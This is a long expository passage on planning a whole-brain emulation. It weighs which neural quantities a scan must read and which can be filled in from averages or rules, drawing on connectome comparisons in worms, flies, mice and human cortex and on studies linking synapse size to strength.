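A planner who decides to fill in a quantity can either give every cell the type average or give each cell a random draw from the type's distribution. The average is the better guess for any single cell. A random draw doubles the expected squared error, to *2 × V(res)*, because the draw and the true value vary independently around the average.

Averages can describe a cell that doesn't behave like any real one. Marder (2023), in *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, describes a study of 164 model neurons that all fired one spike in each burst, although their ion channel densities differed widely. A neuron built from the average densities fired three spikes in each burst. Drawing each density separately at random could also fail, since it might combine values that don't work together. Copying the complete set of densities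 from one randomly chosen cell of the right type is safer.

Filling in averages also makes a population too uniform. *Controlling morpho-electrophysiological variability of neurons with detailed biophysical models* cites evidence that variety among cells of one type affects how a network resists changes in synchrony, as in epilepsy, and how much information the population can carry. For a quantity like the firing threshold, where the independent errors were already tiny, doubling them is worth doing to give the network realistic variety.

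Lachi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability*, tested the choice for entire networks. In their model, a "genome" stores only a mean *μ* and a variance *σ²* for each pair of cell types, and development draws every connection between neurons of types *i* and *j* at random:

*W ~ Normal(μᵢⱼ, σ²ᵢⱼ)*

Networks drawn this way performed better on average than the single network made from the mean strengths. But when the team drew 100 networks to control a simulated four-legged body, first with normal legs and then with long ones, the networks worked but differed widely in how well they handled each leg length.

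The same would happen to a person. If an emulation draws each threshold independently from the human population, the draws average out to the human norm and the woman's shift disappears. Drawing one shift for the entire brain gives her another person's shift. Random draws work for the variation between cells, once the scan has measured any shift the cells share.

Modellers have also filled in wiring at random. Henry Markram's Blue Brain project, which built detailed models of cortical neurons, had no cortical connectome to work from, so it used Peters' rule. This rule assumes that a synapse forms with a fixed probability wherever an axon touches a dendrite. Seung notes that researchers have already found violations of the rule, and he expects many more.

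### The genomic bottleneck

Researchers will presumably shrink the residuals as they learn new rules about how brains grow, but the size of the genome limits how far they can go. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the information in the human genome with the information in the brain's wiring. The genome has about 3 billion nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives a total of about 6 billion bits, or three-quarters of a gigabyte. Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 synapses each. Specifying one of 10¹¹ neurons as a target takes *log₂(10¹¹)*, or about 37 bits, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

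Zador says the genome is at least six orders of magnitude too small to list the brain's connections. His own figures give a ratio of about 600,000, slightly less than that, and in a later paper he and Shuvaev put the gap at five to six orders. By either estimate, the genome must instead contain rules for growing the connections, a constraint Zador calls the genomic bottleneck. The roundworm's genome is large enough for such a list. Shuvaev and colleagues estimate that a full table of connections among the worm's 302 neurons, without their strengths, needs at most about 90,000 bits, while its genome could hold 200 million.

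The comparison is loose because 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits is the size of a list in which any neuron might connect to any other. Real neurons connect mostly to cells within reach. If each had only 10,000 candidates, specifying a connection would take 13 bits instead of 37, and the list would still be about 200,000 times the size of the genome.

A more serious difficulty is that a short rule can fully specify an enormous network. Zador's example is a grid in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. If human brains grew like that, a planner could fill in the whole connectome from the rule. The bottleneck therefore limits how much intricate wiring can be inherited, but showing that people's wiring differs takes separate evidence. *Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) names three sources of variation that no one could predict from the genome alone: noise in development,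 randomness in gene expression, and the environment.

Networks built from compact rules can still perform well. The digit-reading network of Shuvaev and colleagues scored close to the 98 per cent of a fully trained one with 322-fold compression, and 79 per cent with 1,038-fold compression. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who evolved only the probabilities of connection between cell types and obtained networks of spiking neurons with some inborn control of movement. Connections generated from a compact code may also be more robust. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), they withstood noise significantly better than directly trained connections.

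These results make it plausible that general rules could supply much of what a generic human brain needs, but they are less encouraging for copying a particular person. Shuvaev and colleagues judged their compressed networks by task performance, not by how closely each connection matched the original, and two networks can perform a task equally well with different connections.

A planner can read the person's own genome from a blood sample. Two people's genomes differ at roughly one letter in a thousand, so the inherited differences between them come to a few megabytes. In principle, the planner could use the genome to answer the fourth question for anything it fully determines, but nobody knows how to calculate a brain from its genome.

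Chance and experience settle whatever the genome leaves open. Experience produces memories and skills, which almost anyone would want to keep. The effects of chance are harder to judge. Many must be unimportant, such as which of two interchangeable neighbours an axon reached first. But identical twins differ in temperament even though they have nearly the same genome and often grow up in the same home. Accidents of development could be part of the reason, so a planner can discard a quantity set by chance only if it also fails the second question, about behaviour.

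### Types from the genome, memories in the synapses

A genome of less than a gigabyte can hold instructions for building some thousands of cell types, but not a lifetime of memories. This bottleneck fits well with Seung's view that people can share one library of neuron models and differ only in their connectomes. Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, divides the brain along similar lines in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*. He proposes that more than 90 per cent of the brain by volume, including the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, exists solely to run learning algorithms that start with no useful content, while the hypothalamus and brainstem belong to a separate "steering" system. On this view, evolution adds new features to the brain mostly by specifying new kinds of cells and receptors, while learning mostly edits synapses.

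Cell atlases give this some indirect support. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) report that neuron types are most varied in deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex and cerebellum, which contain most of the neurons. They draw the same distinction between learning and steering. This pattern is what one would expect if the genome, which has limited space, encoded many specialized parts for steering and a few parts, repeated many times, for learning. The evidence is indirect because a count of types can't show where any particular memory is stored.

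The main reply is that cells store adjustable values too. A neuron can change its ion channels or gene activity after an experience and keep the change. Pastoll and colleagues found that stellate cells had a lower resonant frequency and wider spikes in mice raised in a much larger cage than in mice from standard cages. The effects on these individual properties were no longer statistically significant when the team excluded the few mice not known to be male. The team also couldn't say whether such differences alter what the circuit does, since different combinations of cell properties can produce the same circuit behavior.

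Both sides could be right about different quantities. Learning may store most of its content in synapses and a little in the cells themselves. If biologists identify the molecules that hold the cells' share, a scan could measure only those molecules in those cells. The steering regions need more care than their small size suggests. They help to set fear, appetite and attachment, so a shift in their cells could change someone's temperament without changing any memories. They also have many cell types with relatively few cells in each, so fewer independent errors are available to cancel out. Filling them in from type averages would be risky, but a scan that sampled some cells of every type could detect the shifts without reading every cell.

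## The wiring diagram

The connectome would be among the hardest layers to read, because a scan would have to follow every axon at a resolution that shows the thinnest ones. Copying even part of it from another brain would save a great deal of work, if one brain's wiring predicts another's closely enough. Nobody has mapped a whole human connectome, so the direct comparisons between individuals come from worms and flies, and the evidence about mammals comes from small blocks of cortex.

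### Genetically identical worms

If genes fixed every connection, genetically identical worms raised in the same conditions would have the same wiring. Witvliet, Mulcahy and colleagues mapped the brains of eight such roundworms at ages from hatching to adulthood (*Connectomes across development reveal principles of brain maturation*, 2021). They cut each brain into thin slices, photographed the slices with an electron microscope, and traced every nerve fibre and chemical synapse.

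The eight worm brains had nearly the same layout. With few exceptions, fibres that touched at hatching still touched in the adults, and most new synapses formed at these existing contacts. The worms differed in which contacts had synapses. About 43 per cent of an adult's connections were variable, meaning that some animals lacked them and their strength followed no consistent trend with age. These connections were weak, averaging 1.4 synapses each against 6.6 for the stable ones, and held only about 16 per cent of all synapses.

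The worms shared their genes and living conditions, so the variable connections probably arose from chance during development and perhaps from small differences in experience. The team checked whether accidental labelling of synapses between neighbouring fibres could explain them, and concluded that it could not. However, the adult figures come from only two of the eight worms.

Motor neurons, which connect to muscles, had the most consistent outputs, and modulatory neurons had the least consistent. Witvliet and colleagues suggest that the exact position of modulatory neurons' synapses may matter less because these cells release chemicals that spread through the surrounding tissue. If that is right, scanning errors in their output wiring could do less harm than errors in that of motor neurons.

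### Three hemispheres from two flies

The fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. FlyWire maps one female's entire brain, and the hemibrain maps most of one side of another female's central brain, so researchers can compare three hemispheres. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* matched neurons across the three and counted how often the same wiring recurred.

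About 32,000 neurons lie wholly within FlyWire's central brain, and the left and right sides differ by only 27 neurons. An estimated 99 per cent of the hemibrain's neurons have a counterpart of very similar shape in FlyWire. The number of synapses per cell type also matches well, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two sides of one fly. Between flies, the correlation is 0.92 for outgoing synapses and 0.76 for incoming ones.

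The connections themselves agree less well. In the table below, a "connection" means all the synapses from one cell type to another.

| | Left and right sides of one fly | Two different flies |
|---|---|---|
| Cell types with unequal numbers of cells | About 1 in 6 | About 1 in 3 |
| Connections that also appear in the other brain or hemisphere | About 60% | 53% |
| Correlation between connection strengths | 0.97 | 0.80 |
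| Average size elsewhere of a connection with 30 synapses in one hemisphere | 31 synapses | 29 synapses |
| Weakest quarter of those connections | 21 synapses or fewer | Fewer than 13 synapses |

According to the paper's summary, over half of the connections are unique to one brain. The 53 per cent figure implies a slightly smaller share, but that share would rise if a connection had to appear in all three hemispheres to count as recurring. Most of the connections that don't recur are weak. A connection with a single synapse in the hemibrain had a 42 per cent chance of appearing in a given FlyWire hemisphere and a 16 per cent chance of appearing in both. Connections with more than ten synapses recurred over 90 per cent of the time. They make up only 16 per cent of connections but hold about 79 per cent of the synapses.

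The two sides of a fly's brain share the same genes, food and upbringing, but they differ in which connections exist almost as often as two flies do. Most of the difference between flies must therefore come from chance in development or mistakes in the maps, and only the small remainder can come from inherited differences and separate life histories.

Connection strengths suggest a larger difference between flies. At a correlation of 0.80, one fly's connection strengths account for about 64 per cent of the variance in another's, against 94 per cent for the opposite side of the same brain. Part of the gap is technical, because the hemibrain cuts off many neurons at its edges and its makers used a different kind of electron microscope. When the researchers measured each connection as a share of the receiving cells' total input, it was almost equally likely to recur within a brain and between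 brains.

These figures probably overstate how consistent the fly's wiring is. The team could not find about a third of the hemibrain's proposed cell types in FlyWire. The neurons it did match across all three hemispheres account for less than half of the central brain's connections, and the remaining connections may be less predictable. Some strong connections also differ between hemispheres. For example, one neuron on the right side of FlyWire receives 34 synapses from a cell type that makes none onto its counterparts on the left or in the hemibrain.

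The researchers assume that connections critical to brain function should recur in every brain, which is a sensible way to look for the wiring that all flies need. A planner copying an individual has to focus on the connections that don't recur, because another brain could supply the ones that do. The connections that don't recur are either noise or part of what makes this individual different, and discarding all connections with fewer than ten synapses would discard both.

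### Biological variation and mapping errors

Connectomes contain mistakes because software misses some synapses and detects others that don't exist, and many real synapses remain on fragments that nobody has joined to a neuron. To see how much of the difference between FlyWire's two sides such mistakes could produce, the fly researchers simulated them. They started from an estimate of the true wiring, removed synapses at the rate at which tracing leaves them unattached, and then added and deleted others at the detector's known error rates. Repeating this many times gave the range of strengths that errors alone could produce for each connection.

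On average, 65 per cent of the differences between left and right fell inside that range, and for weak connections nearly all did. One connection had 30 synapses on the left and 23 on the right, a gap that needs no biological explanation. The researchers advise against drawing conclusions from differences of 30 per cent or less.

A difference that errors could have caused may still be real, so the simulation gives a lower bound on biological variation, and the true amount could be much higher. The maps can't show whether differences in weak connections are real. A human scan of the same quality would have the same problem, because it would record a person's unusual weak connections along with thousands of false ones. Having independent groups trace the same images would show how much of the variation comes from tracing, but not how many synapses the images failed to capture.

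### From the eye to the mushroom body

Some fly circuits are extremely regular. Each small lens of the eye sits over eight light-sensitive cells, and six of these send their axons to six different neighbouring targets. Despite this complicated pattern, only about one cell in 2,500 sends its axon to the wrong target, according to *Imprecision in Vision*, a review of wiring in the fly's visual system (Wernet and Silies, 2026).

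Other connections in the same system are much less consistent. A motion-detecting neuron called Tm9 occurs once in each of the roughly 800 columns that process the eye's image. Every Tm9 cell gets input from a few reliable partners, but many other cell types connect to it only in some columns, with no visible pattern. Tm9 cells also vary in how they respond to light, and Wernet and Silies think the differences in wiring might explain why. They also raise the possibility of degeneracy, in which different wiring produces the same response. If the circuits are degenerate, a planner could fill in many of these connections by rule without changing what the fly sees.

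The temperature at which a fly develops also affects its wiring. Flies raised in the cold form more synapses between light-sensitive cells and their partners than flies raised in the heat. A whole population of cells shares this shift, so a scan could detect it by sampling some of them.

Sampling can't recover the wiring of the mushroom body, the brain region where flies learn what smells predict. Its main neurons, the Kenyon cells, each take input from a handful of odour channels, chosen largely at random. A smell therefore activates a small set of Kenyon cells that differs from fly to fly. When a fly learns that the smell is dangerous, the synapses from that set onto output neurons change. Copying those changes into another fly's mushroom body would alter the synapses of cells that respond to different smells, so the memory would be lost or linked to the wrong smell.

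The mushroom body also had the biggest mismatch in cell numbers between the two flies. FlyWire has about 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side, and the hemibrain has 1,917. One type is almost twice as common in FlyWire, possibly because that fly had too little protein as a larva, which can raise the number of these cells. Each cell of this type in FlyWire receives input from about 5.8 odour channels, compared with 8.8 in the hemibrain. Even so, the type as a whole receives the same share of the mushroom body's synapses in both flies, and the balance between excitation and inhibition is similar. One fly's wiring diagram could therefore supply these overall figures for the other, but not the inputs of any particular Kenyon cell.

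*Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* adds a map of a male fly's central nervous system. Kyllmann and Keesey report that the raw inputs were alike in male and female brains, but that connections differed in higher-order regions, as they also did in the earlier comparisons. A planner can easily handle this kind of difference by borrowing from a brain of the same sex.

### Peters' rule and the mouse cortex

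In the fly comparison, 59 per cent of the matched types have just one cell per hemisphere, so researchers can often find the corresponding neuron in another animal. A cell type in human cortex may have millions of members, none of which has an identifiable counterpart in another person's brain. For cortex, other brains can therefore supply only general rules about which kinds of cells connect and how often.

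The simplest candidate is Peters' rule, the Blue Brain modellers' assumption that proximity alone decides where synapses form. The expected number of synapses between two neurons is then

*N = k × L*

where *L* is the length over which the axon and dendrite run close together and *k* is the same for every pair of cells.

Testing the rule requires data on both the activity and the wiring of the same neurons. The MICrONS project recorded neurons in the visual cortex of a single mouse while it watched videos, then mapped about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue with an electron microscope. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* (Ding, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) used these data to compare 4,811 neurons that received synapses from 148 excitatory neurons with bystanders, neurons whose dendrites came within 5 micrometres of the same axon but received no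 synapse from it.

The partners' responses to the videos were more like the sending neuron's than the bystanders' were, whereas Peters' rule alone would predict equal similarity. The researchers also used a model of each neuron to separate the feature it responds to from the part of the visual field where it responds to that feature. Neurons that responded to nearby parts of the visual field had axons and dendrites that ran together for longer, so proximity already accounted for the partners' similarity in location. Only a shared preference for features made synapses more likely than proximity predicted.

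The researchers also found that neurons receiving input from the same cell resembled one another more than this pairwise rule predicts. A later analysis of the same mouse, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026), reported that receiving neurons tolerate more variation in an image than the neurons that send them input.

Rules like these only slightly narrow the options for a pair of cells. In the mouse's primary visual cortex, synapses formed at an average of 1.12 per millimetre of shared path. An axon and a dendrite that ran together for 50 micrometres would therefore form 0.056 synapses on average, which gives them about a 1 in 18 chance of connecting. Even if similar preferences doubled the rate, which is a generous assumption, the chance would be only about 1 in 9. Similarity is an even weaker predictor of synapse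 size, with a correlation of 0.032 that explains about a tenth of one per cent of the variance.

Using the rule to fill in wiring would also require knowing every neuron's preferences. A scan of a preserved brain doesn't record them, and they depend largely on the missing wiring.

Inhibitory neurons are more selective about their targets. Schneider-Mizell, Bodor and colleagues studied all the inhibitory neurons among 1,352 cells in a column of the MICrONS tissue (*Cell-type-specific inhibitory circuitry from a connectomic census of mouse visual cortex*, 2024). Many favoured some kinds of excitatory cell and avoided others mixed in among them. Diverse groups of inhibitory neurons also shared targets, with some contacting the cell body and others the outer dendrites.

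Twenty-nine of the cells specialized in inhibiting other inhibitory neurons. Eight of these concentrated on the neurons that inhibit cells at or near the cell body, and together they reached 56 of the 58 such neurons in the column. This is close to a fixed rule at the level of cell types. But each target received an average of 10.5 synapses from the eight cells combined, at 3.1 synapses per connection, so on average only three or four of the eight connected to it. Some missing links probably reflect incomplete tracing, since the team estimates that it captured 50 to 75 per cent of a typical axon's output. Even with a strong rule for types, the chance that a given specialist connects to a given target could be close to 50 per cent.

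MICrONS shows that even a complete set of known wiring rules for the piece of cortex it mapped would leave most individual connections undetermined. It can't show how mice differ from one another, because all the tissue came from one animal.

### A cubic millimetre of human cortex

In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a reconstruction of about a cubic millimetre of human temporal cortex, which surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy to reach the diseased tissue below. The sample contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses. Most connected neurons share just one synapse, but occasionally an axon makes as many as 50 synapses on a single cell.

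In the fly, the number of synapses in a connection best predicted whether it would recur in another brain. If most human cortical connections have only one synapse, that number is of little use here, although the two counts aren't strictly comparable. The fly figures pool whole cell types, and the human block cuts off most of the axons that pass through it. The rare 50-synapse connections might be part of a plan that all human brains share, or they might reflect something this patient learned. Finding out would require comparing matching pieces of cortex from several people.

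### Flies whose wiring predicts their behaviour

Differences in wiring matter for planning an emulation only if they change behavior. *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila* (Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues, 2025) lists several cases in which small differences in a fly's circuits predict its habits. The best-tested case involves the dorsal cluster neurons, visual cells that send axons from one side of the brain to the other.

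In that experiment, single flies walked back and forth between two black stripes that they could not reach. Some kept to a narrow path and others wandered. A fly's path was about as wide when the experimenters retested the fly on other days, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.77. The trait did not run in families, since the offspring of the straightest walkers behaved like those of the widest wanderers.

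The experimenters then imaged the dorsal cluster neurons of 103 flies. The more the two sides of a fly's brain differed in the axons reaching the medulla, a visual area, the narrower its path (*r* = −0.67). This asymmetry accounts for about 45 per cent of the variance in path width between flies. The team had searched through 36 measures of behaviour and 37 of anatomy, so some correlations would have looked strong by chance, but one this large among 103 flies is very unlikely to be due to chance.

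Two further tests suggest that the wiring causes the behaviour. When the team blocked the neurons' output, the correlation disappeared. When it deprived flies of sight in one eye, another way of making their vision unequal, those that had wandered widely walked a narrower path. The whole group of 79 flies also showed this effect, which matters because animals chosen for an extreme score often score closer to average the second time anyway.

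This asymmetry has to be read from the individual fly under the four questions for sorting quantities, because it differs between individuals, alters behaviour and lasts, and neither the genome nor the cell type predicts it. A model built from averages would give every fly the same path.

Later results are weaker. Churgin and colleagues had flies choose between two unpleasant smells and then measured how their brains responded to odours. Activity in the neurons that carry smell signals inward explained 20 per cent of the variance in preference among 69 flies. The team also looked for a physical difference by measuring the density of a protein found at the release sites of synapses onto those neurons. This density explained 22 per cent of the variance in the first 22 flies, but only 8.8 per cent in all 53.

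These percentages can make the measurements seem more predictive than they are. Knowing a fly's wiring asymmetry would reduce the typical error in predicting its path by about a quarter, and knowing the density of the protein would reduce the error in predicting its choice of smell by less than 5 per cent. But noise in the behavioural tests hides part of the true effect. Churgin and colleagues estimate that brain activity would explain 46 per cent of the variance in preference if they could measure both perfectly, though the plausible range is 6 to 90 per cent.

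Mellert, Williamson and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic and Environmental Control of Neurodevelopmental Robustness in Drosophila*, studied a group of neurons in the fly's equivalent of the spinal cord. Strains in which one unusual form of these neurons was common also had many flies that were slow to take off. This is limited evidence about individual flies, because strains differ in many other ways that could delay takeoff.

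These traits are all simple, and each study examined a single circuit. Still, the results are evidence that chance differences in wiring don't always cancel out, and they show that such differences can matter close to the senses, where wiring is usually most regular.

### Which regions to read

Applying this evidence to people involves a lot of guesswork, because no one has compared the synaptic wiring of two human brains. The table gives a provisional judgment for each part of the brain.

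| Region | What other brains can probably supply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Retina and first sensory relays | Layout, cell types and most strong connections | Fill in by rule, after sampling each type for shifts that its cells share |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Cell types and main connections | Read cell numbers and strong connections on both sides; sample the weak ones |
| Cerebellum and striatum | Layout and rules for each type | Read which inputs reach which cells |
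| Cortex and hippocampus | Layout and the odds of connection between types | Read every connection the scan can resolve |
| Long-range tracts | Which regions connect | Read the path and targets of each axon |

The cerebellum is in the "read" group because it resembles the mushroom body. In both, a very large number of small cells each sample a few inputs, and learning changes the synapses those cells make. Filling in the hypothalamus and brainstem from general biology is riskier than their regular wiring might suggest, because an imbalance in a circuit for fear or attachment could affect someone's temperament. In the dorsal cluster neurons, a similar imbalance in a few dozen cells can give an animal a lasting habit.

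If Steven Byrnes is right that more than 90 per cent of the brain exists to run learning algorithms, then most of the brain is in regions whose wiring the scan must read in full, and general biology can fill in little of the wiring.

### Errors a scan could tolerate

A scan of the wiring doesn't have to be perfect. In regular regions, it could miss many weak connections at random, and modellers could replace them by rule. A fly works well even though the wiring on its left and right sides appears to differ in about 40 per cent of connections. The real tolerance is probably smaller, since some of that difference comes from mistakes in the maps.

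Learned connections can also survive scattered losses. In the earlier example of the brother's name, the learned changes totaled 1,000 units, against about 100 units of unrelated variation. If the scan missed a random tenth of those synapses, the learned total would fall to about 900 units and the name would still stand out. But if the missing tenth all came from one kind of input, perhaps because its axons were too thin to trace, the receiving cells would lose input on one side only, and the resulting imbalance could be as large as the learned total.

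The most damaging errors affect many synapses at once. If tracing breaks off near the base of an axon, the reconstructed neuron loses every connection beyond the break. Some neurons in FlyWire lack an entire axon or dendrite for this reason, often where bundles of fibres cross the middle of the brain. A false join gives one cell another cell's connections. In the mouse column, Schneider-Mizell and colleagues made more than 46,000 corrections to 1,352 neurons, or about 34 per cell, and the inhibitory axons were still incomplete.

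Even an error that affects the whole brain can be harmless if someone notices it. The images behind FlyWire were mirror-reversed, which researchers discovered only while labelling the neurons. Every connection was still correct relative to the others, so they could fix the problem by relabelling left and right. A broken axon is harder to repair, because the missing part may be one of thousands of similar fragments. Proofreaders of a human scan should therefore check the main trunks of axons and dendrites first and leave single synapses until last.

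## The strength and molecular type of each synapse

Even a perfect wiring diagram would leave out how strongly each synapse acts. One connection in the cortex may shift the receiving cell's voltage by a tenth of a millivolt and another by more than ten millivolts. In the earlier example of the brother's name, learning changed only the strength of existing synapses, so a scan of the wiring alone would miss the memory.

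### What determines a synapse's effect

The end of an axon holds neurotransmitter in small packets called vesicles. Some of them sit docked at release sites, against the membrane that faces the other cell. When a spike arrives, each site releases its vesicle with a certain probability, and sometimes no site releases anything. In the simplest model, a synapse has *n* sites with release probability *p*, and each vesicle changes the receiving cell's voltage by *q*. Then

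*mean response = n × p × q*

*CV = √((1 − p) / (n × p))*

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation of the response divided by its mean. A synapse with a high CV is unreliable.

The value of *q* depends mostly on the number of receptors opposite the release site. It also depends on the synapse's position, because a voltage change shrinks as it spreads along a dendrite towards the cell body. A wiring scan shows the position but doesn't directly show *p*.

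Synapses with the same mean response can behave differently. Suppose each vesicle produces 0.2 mV. A synapse with three sites and a release probability of 0.5 has a mean response of 0.3 mV, and so does one with six sites and a probability of 0.25. The synapse with six sites is less reliable (its coefficient of variation is 0.71, against 0.58), and it will probably respond differently to a rapid burst of spikes. Synapses with a low release probability tend to facilitate, meaning their responses grow during a burst, while those with a high probability tend to depress, meaning their responses shrink. These changes fade within seconds, so a scan doesn't have to capture how far a synapse had facilitated or depressed at the moment of preservation. An emulation does need data on how each synapse tends to behave in a burst.

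Release probability could be a serious problem for anyone working from still images. *Translaminar circuits formed by the pyramidal cells in the superficial layers*, a paper on the visual cortex of cats, describes an experiment by Henry Markram and colleagues on pairs of connected cells in rat cortex. The strength of the connections varied 20-fold but was only weakly related to the number of synapses or their position on the dendrite. Based on simulations, Markram's team attributed most of the variation to release probability.

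### What cell types predict

If the types of the two cells determined how a synapse behaves, a planner could fill in the synapse's properties from a library. Campagnola, Seeman and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of this idea, reported in *Local Connectivity and Synaptic Dynamics in Mouse and Human Neocortex*. They kept slices of mouse visual cortex alive in a dish, along with slices of human cortex that surgeons had removed from patients. They recorded from up to eight neurons at once, made each one fire in turn and looked for responses in the others. They tested 22,833 possible connections and found 1,665, of which 199 were human.

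Cell type predicted short-term dynamics fairly well for excitatory synapses, and the receiving cell's type mattered most. Synapses onto Sst cells, a group of inhibitory neurons, were unreliable at first and facilitated strongly. Synapses onto Pvalb cells and onto other excitatory cells mostly depressed. *Target cell-specific synaptic dynamics of excitatory to inhibitory neuron connections* (Kim, Radaelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that dynamics depend on the target cell in human cortex too. For inhibitory synapses, the sending cell's type partly predicted the dynamics. Pvalb cells' synapses were fast and depressed strongly, but the other groups overlapped a good deal.

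Strength was much harder to predict. Among connections between large excitatory cells of one type in layer 5 of the mouse cortex, the middle half of the responses ranged from 0.13 to 0.5 mV, nearly a fourfold difference. If strengths follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 1.4 doublings. The invented table used earlier to illustrate residual variation was based on a standard deviation of one doubling, so if anything it made filling in look more accurate than it is. Some of the measured spread is probably noise.

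Inhibitory neurons also form electrical synapses, channels that let current pass directly between two cells. Campagnola and colleagues found that 96 per cent of these joined cells of the same group. But even among Pvalb cells in the upper layers, where electrical synapses were most common, only about 17 per cent of the tested pairs had one. Someone building an emulation would therefore still have to find out which pairs to connect.

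A library of synaptic dynamics would have to come from human tissue. Campagnola and colleagues measured typical excitatory responses of 0.37 mV in layers 2 and 3 of human cortex and 0.10 mV in the same layers of mouse cortex. Human excitatory synapses were also more reliable and recovered faster from a burst, and their dynamics changed steadily with cortical depth, which the team did not see in mice. Excitatory axon endings in human layer 5 also hold more vesicles than those reported in other species, according to the review *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*. Modellers would also have to correct the recordings for conditions in the dish, because temperature and calcium concentration both alter release probability (*Shared and divergent principles of synaptic transmission between cortical excitatory neurons*).

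These surveys don't show how much synapses of one type differ from person to person. Experiments that take many recordings from each patient may be the best way to find out. *Electrophysiological classification of human layer 2–3 pyramidal neurons reveals subtype-specific synaptic interactions* reports 1,419 connections in tissue from 23 people, or about 60 per person. With samples of that size, researchers could start to distinguish a shift shared by all of a person's synapses from the ordinary variation among them.

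### Estimating strength from size

Cell types don't predict a synapse's strength, so a scan has to find it another way. Nobody can record from every synapse in a human brain, but an electron microscope can show each one's size. Most excitatory synapses in the cortex sit on spines, tiny knobs on the dendrite. The microscope shows the volume of the spine's head, the docked vesicles on the sending side, and the postsynaptic density, a dark patch of receptors and supporting proteins on the receiving side.

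Simone Holler and colleagues tested whether a synapse's size predicts its strength. According to the University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength*, they inserted electrodes into two neighbouring cells in a slice of mouse cortex, made one cell fire and measured the response in the other. They then filled both cells with dye, marked every point where the two touched, and used an electron microscope to identify which of these points were synapses and measure them. Larger synapses produced stronger responses. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a landmark for emulation because it could allow modellers to assign strengths to a wiring diagram made from images alone.

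The university's account doesn't say how many cell pairs were measured or how strong the correlation was, and a planner would need both to judge how far to trust the rule. Each data point required a successful recording from both cells and a long search under the microscope, so the sample is unlikely to be large.

Holler's team also concluded that a single synapse has several sites that can release vesicles at the same time, whereas the conventional view allowed only one vesicle per spike. Size may therefore reflect *n* as well as the number of receptors. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found that larger spines in rat hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories of events, faced more docked vesicles. They also cite earlier evidence that release probability rises with size. If so, images contain some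 information about release probability, to which Markram's team attributed most of the variation.

The conversion from synapse size to strength may vary across the brain. *miR‐124‐dependent tagging of synapses by synaptopodin enables input‐specific homeostatic plasticity* reports that when a toxin blocked all spikes in cultured neurons, the relation between a synapse's size and its receptor content differed from that in untreated cultures. A region that had been unusually quiet before death might therefore need its own conversion. Tissue preparation also affects measured size. In *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, Plaza-Alonso, Cano-Astorga and colleagues (2025) increased their measurements of synapse area in human brain tissue by 7 to 8 per cent to allow for shrinkage. Calibrating the scan on a sample can correct this kind of error.

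In the fly larva, synapses can be counted instead of measured. Barnes, Bonnéry and Cardona (2022), in *Synaptic counts approximate synaptic contact area in Drosophila*, found that the number of synapses between two neurons accurately predicts their total synaptic contact area. Counting doesn't help much in the mammalian cortex, where most connections between excitatory cells have only one synapse.

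Measuring only the strong synapses would save work because there are few of them, but ignoring the weak ones could change what a cell responds to. In mouse visual cortex, strong synapses join the cells with the most similar visual preferences. But *How synaptic strength, short-term plasticity, and input synchrony contribute* also cites work on ferrets in which a neuron's preference depended on the combined weight of all its active synapses, and the strong ones alone did not predict it.

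### How much information a synapse's size holds

An axon occasionally makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes, and the receiving cell's activity is much the same at each. If a synapse's history determines its size, the two should be the same size, and any difference shows how imprecisely the brain controls it. Bartol and colleagues found 17 such pairs, ten in a block of rat hippocampus about 6 micrometres across and seven in tissue from two other animals.

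The paired spine heads were nearly identical in volume, with a median coefficient of variation of 0.083. Pairs made by one axon on different dendrites were no more alike than spines chosen at random. The largest spine head in the block had about 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated that an ideal observer could distinguish about 26 sizes within this range 69 per cent of the time. Each size is about 17 per cent larger than the one below it, and specifying one of 26 takes *log₂(26)*, or about 4.7 bits.

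This precision is surprising because synapses are so unreliable. To average out the randomness of release to a CV of 0.083, a synapse needs

*number of spikes = (1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)*

With a release probability of 0.1, that comes to about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike a second, and with 0.5 it takes about two and a half minutes. Synapses would therefore have to adjust their size according to activity over minutes. Other sources of noise would make the time longer.

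A synapse could hold 4.7 bits only if all 26 sizes were equally common. Small spines are far more common than large ones, so real synapses probably hold less. Seventeen pairs is also a small sample. Bartol and colleagues left out three synapses from a single axon swelling, where one spine was clearly larger than the other two. They suspected that competition for resources had made this group unusual, but including it would have made the brain's control of spine size look less precise.

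Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, used a larger sample and reached a different picture. They mapped 1,960 synapses among 334 excitatory cells of one type in mouse visual cortex. The sizes fitted two overlapping groups better than one. The typical spine head in the "large" group had about 4.5 times the volume of the typical one in the "small" group, and 23 per cent of synapses belonged to the large group. In this model, a synapse's size on a logarithmic scale is the sum of a two-state part and a graded part:

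*log(size) = state (small or large) + graded variation*

Whether a synapse is in the small or the large state accounts for about 57 per cent of the variance, calculated from the published averages and spreads. But the state carries only about 0.8 bits per synapse, because most synapses are in the small state.

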